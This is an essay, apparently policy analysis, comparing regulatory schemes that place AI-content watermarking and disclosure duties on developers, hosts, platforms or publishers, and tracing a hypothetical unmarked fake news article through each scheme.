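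The 30% in the survey objected to watermarking when a rival didn't do it, so one reply is to require every rival to watermark. Anthropic made this argument to its own users, pointing out that the EU requires all providers serving its market to mark AI content. But the rule puts providers on equal terms only inside the EU. Anthropic applies its text watermark worldwide because it has no durable way to limit it to one region, while OpenAI leaves its own off by default outside the EU, so a Canadian who dislikes watermarks can still switch from Claude to ChatGPT.

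Common rules also do little to stop someone from running a downloaded model without the watermark. According to Fábrega and colleagues, every current watermark for open models is trivial to remove. They also quote a warning from NIST, the US standards agency, that malicious actors often use freely available models and can easily remove the safeguards. Brookings' *Detecting AI fingerprints* concludes that a realistic aim is to identify most content from popular models, and that watermarks will be of limited use in high-stakes settings. OpenAI plans to open-source its text watermark, which would help operators of open models only if they want to mark their output.

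Lawmakers could extend the duty to people who modify models. AB 3211, a California bill that died on the state Senate floor in 2024, would have counted anyone who "substantially modifies" a publicly available generative system as a provider. To enforce such a rule, a regulator would have to find the modifier, who may be known only by an account name on a model-sharing site. A hobbyist could also break the rule by accident, since modest fine-tuning can remove most of a watermark's signal.

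Fábrega and colleagues raise a similar concern about seven bills that forbid anyone to remove disclosures. Ordinary image compression or automatic tidying of spaces can destroy a mark, and researchers have to remove marks to test how robust they are. Of the seven, only the Ohio bill requires an intention to conceal that AI made the content.

Another option is to make the sites that host model weights responsible, as California will from 2027. There are far fewer hosts than modifiers, and a host can test a model before listing it. The Consumer Technology Association, a US trade body, opposed the California bill because it would impose requirements before the standards and tools for meeting them were ready. This objection is strong for open weights because, until marks can survive routine fine-tuning, a host would have to either remove most open generators or accept marks that the next user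 can delete.

Removing open models would also harm the people who trace AI content. Fábrega and colleagues cite a European Parliament briefing arguing that open models make it easier for forensic researchers to build deepfake detectors. Many of the likelihood methods for text also need a model's weights. A host could not recall copies that people had already downloaded, so investigators might lose access to a model that propagandists still had.

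A duty on developers also gives them much control over the evidence. Nemecek and colleagues point out that Anthropic will calibrate its own detector, decide who may use it and settle disputes about its results. A writer it wrongly flags could challenge the finding only through the company's own tools. Developers could also identify customers by giving each one a different key. The key that matched a text would then reveal the customer, even if the text contained no personal information. Anthropic says nobody can trace its watermark to a user, but outsiders can't check how it assigns keys.

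Nemecek and colleagues propose accredited audits of how companies manage their keys, published error rates and a process outside the company for disputing attributions. They also want a standard way to submit text to every provider's detector. These measures would make developers' evidence more trustworthy but would not provide such evidence for unmarked models.

### Platforms

Platforms are the last point at which anyone can attach information to content before a large audience sees it. Rijsbosch and colleagues argue that the platforms that spread content also have a responsibility to act, because people can easily remove marks added during generation. OpenAI similarly argues that information about a file's origin is useful only if it survives beyond the first platform. Its *Supporting Europe’s work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026) calls for contributions from everyone along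 the chain. Developers have an interest in sharing the burden, but the audits support their argument, since all eight platforms in The Washington Post's test removed the signed record.

The main objection is that platforms can read only the marks that exist. To identify unmarked AI content, they would have to judge it by its style or pixels, and even a small error rate would harm many people. When Desai and colleagues used Google's chatbot model Gemini 4 Carbon to detect AI text, it wrongly flagged about 0.01% of older human documents and 0.5% of newer news articles. A platform that checked 10 million human-written posts a day would wrongly label about 1,000 of them at the lower rate and 50,000 at the higher one. Social media posts are also usually shorter than the documents in that study, which makes them harder to judge.

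Platforms can ask uploaders instead. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026) describes the usual methods, such as a switch on the upload page or an option for labelling advertisements. These methods work only when uploaders are honest and know how the content was made, and people who repost videos often don't know.

A narrower duty would require platforms only to preserve and display the marks they receive, which avoids guesswork. Consumer Reports, a US consumer organisation, supported California's platform rules because they would show people the information that developers already have to embed. The European Commission's election guidelines for large platforms recommend that a label stay on an item when other users share it on the same platform.

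A regulator can easily check compliance by uploading a marked file, looking for a label and downloading the file again. Platforms can also read at least some marks. OpenAI's *Content provenance* describes an interface that lets other software check images and audio for OpenAI's marks. A platform doesn't have to identify the model, because it can copy the model's name from the record if there is one.

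This duty is much less useful for text. A text watermark survives copying and pasting without the platform's help, but the platform can't read it unless the developer grants access to its detector. Signed records can also contain false or incomplete information, which a platform would then show to its users. Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Legislative Scoring Report* lists the lack of penalties for false or misleading disclosures as a gap in the California act.

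Labels on AI content may lead viewers to assume that unlabelled content is genuine. Consumer Reports supported the rules for cameras partly because they would let photographers mark real pictures. These marks could help a newspaper prove that a photograph is authentic, although millions of older cameras would keep producing unmarked pictures.

### Publishers and other deployers

A publisher knows how it produced an article, chooses to publish it and already answers to readers for its accuracy. When the source is an open-weight model running on the publisher's own computer, the publisher may also be the only party that knows which variant wrote the text. A duty on publishers doesn't depend on watermarking technology, and it can target the uses that worry lawmakers most. Fábrega and colleagues found 26 bills and laws that place the duty on users, and 17 of them cover elections and political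 communication.

Most of these rules don't require the user to name the model, but a Colorado law requires the people it covers to embed the tool's identity in the file's metadata, along with the date and time of creation. Fábrega and colleagues doubt that most users have the technical skill to do this.

One objection to placing the duty on users is that people who want to deceive won't comply. Scientists rarely disclose AI use even when their journals require it, and propagandists have much more reason to hide it. Fábrega and colleagues add that such a duty gives regulators many more people to supervise and raises difficult questions about anonymity and free expression.

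The duty still gives a regulator something to enforce when it catches a deceiver. Showing that a campaign failed to disclose its use of AI may be easier than showing that it intended to mislead voters. The duty would also give honest publishers a common rule to follow. For content that passes through several companies, the US Federal Communications Commission asked in 2024 whether broadcasters should simply ask their suppliers if a political advertisement contains AI-generated content. A newspaper that buys articles from an agency could do the same.

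The EU's exemption for text under editorial review creates a separate problem because the Act sets no minimum amount of review. A careless site could name an editor and claim that this person reviews everything it publishes.

The best argument for the exemption is that a named publisher who must answer for errors protects readers better than a label would. Labels also become less informative when they cover every use of AI. Seventeen of the documents that Fábrega and colleagues analysed cover any use of AI, which, if read literally, could include AI-based spelling correction or automatic brightening of a phone photograph.

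Regulators could also test a doubtful claim of editorial review. Suppose a site with one editor publishes 200 articles a day. Reviewing each for five minutes would take nearly 17 hours, so the editor almost certainly doesn't review them all. This test would not catch a small propaganda site that publishes three articles a day and has a person approve each one. Such a site could lawfully omit the disclosure, even if its articles were false.

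### One unmarked article under each scheme

Suppose the operator of a small site called the Eastport Ledger uses a fine-tuned variant of Alibaba's Qwen to write a 900-word article about a nonexistent corruption inquiry into a real mayor. The article carries no watermark or label. A reader pastes the full text into a post on a large platform, where thousands of people in the EU see it, and the mayor complains to a regulator.

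If the duty lies with developers, the regulator must first decide which company or person it applies to. Neither Alibaba nor anyone who fine-tuned its model appears to have a marking duty under the AI Act for publishing only weights. The duty falls on whoever turned the variant into a working system. If the site's operator did this, it may count as both the system's provider and its deployer, because the Act also covers putting a system into service for one's own use.

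If the operator used another company's writing app instead, that company should have marked the text. To hold it responsible, the regulator would have to prove that the article came from its app. Without a mark, the evidence would be mostly stylistic, and the exact model variant would probably be missing from any list of candidates. Even correctly tracing the article to Qwen would point to Alibaba, which appears to have no duty here.

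If the regulator already suspects the app, an easier option is to generate new texts with it and check them for marks, much as Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig did with 50 image generators. That could prove that the app's provider is breaking the rules without anyone tracing the Ledger article. It wouldn't work if the variant ran only on the operator's private server, because outsiders couldn't test it.

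If platforms only have a duty to preserve and display marks, the platform has done nothing wrong, because it received plain text with no mark. To prove a breach, the regulator would have to show that the upload carried a readable mark and that the platform removed or hid it, but not which model produced the text. Under a broader rule like China's, the platform might have to label the post as suspected AI content. It could use a general AI detector to do this without identifying the model, but it would risk labelling posts by human writers too.

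If the duty lies with publishers, the Ledger's operator is responsible. Under the EU rule, the regulator must show that AI generated or manipulated the text and that the operator published it to inform the public on a matter of public interest. It makes no difference whether the text came from Qwen, Claude or an unknown variant. The operator might claim that an editor had reviewed the text. Useful evidence could include instructions to the model left in other articles, an implausible number of articles per editor, or files on the operator's server. An AI detector's result could support the case but would be weak evidence alone.

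The mayor may also have a claim for defamation, which would concern the false accusation and not how the operator wrote it.

| Duty | What a regulator must prove | Must it name the model? | Result for the Ledger article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers or app companies mark output, starting from a found article | The article came from their system, which failed to mark it | Yes, or at least the system | Fails unless other evidence identifies the system |
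| Developers or app companies mark output, starting from a suspect system | New outputs from that system carry no mark | No, the system is already known | Works for a public app, but not for a private server |
| Hosts refuse systems that don't add marks | The host knowingly offered such a system | Not to inspect the host, but yes to link it to the article | California's rule doesn't cover text-only models |
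| Platforms preserve and show marks | The upload had a readable mark that the platform removed or hid | No | No breach, because there was no mark |
| Platforms label suspected AI content | The platform ignored signs of AI | No | Depends on an uncertain detector |
| Publishers disclose AI use | AI made the text and the disclosure rule applies | No | Works if the regulator can find the operator and prove AI use |

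The publisher's duty therefore depends on finding a person. Cebrian and colleagues agree that accountability ultimately lies with people, but call identifying the source model a crucial step towards finding them. That is true for many closed models. If the Ledger's operator had used Claude, a watermark match could have justified asking Anthropic to search its records for the account. If the operator had used a downloaded model, its name would lead only to a page from which thousands of people may have downloaded it. The Ledger's domain registration, hosting bills and advertising payments are more likely to identify its operator, and investigators may learn which model wrote the article only after they find the server.
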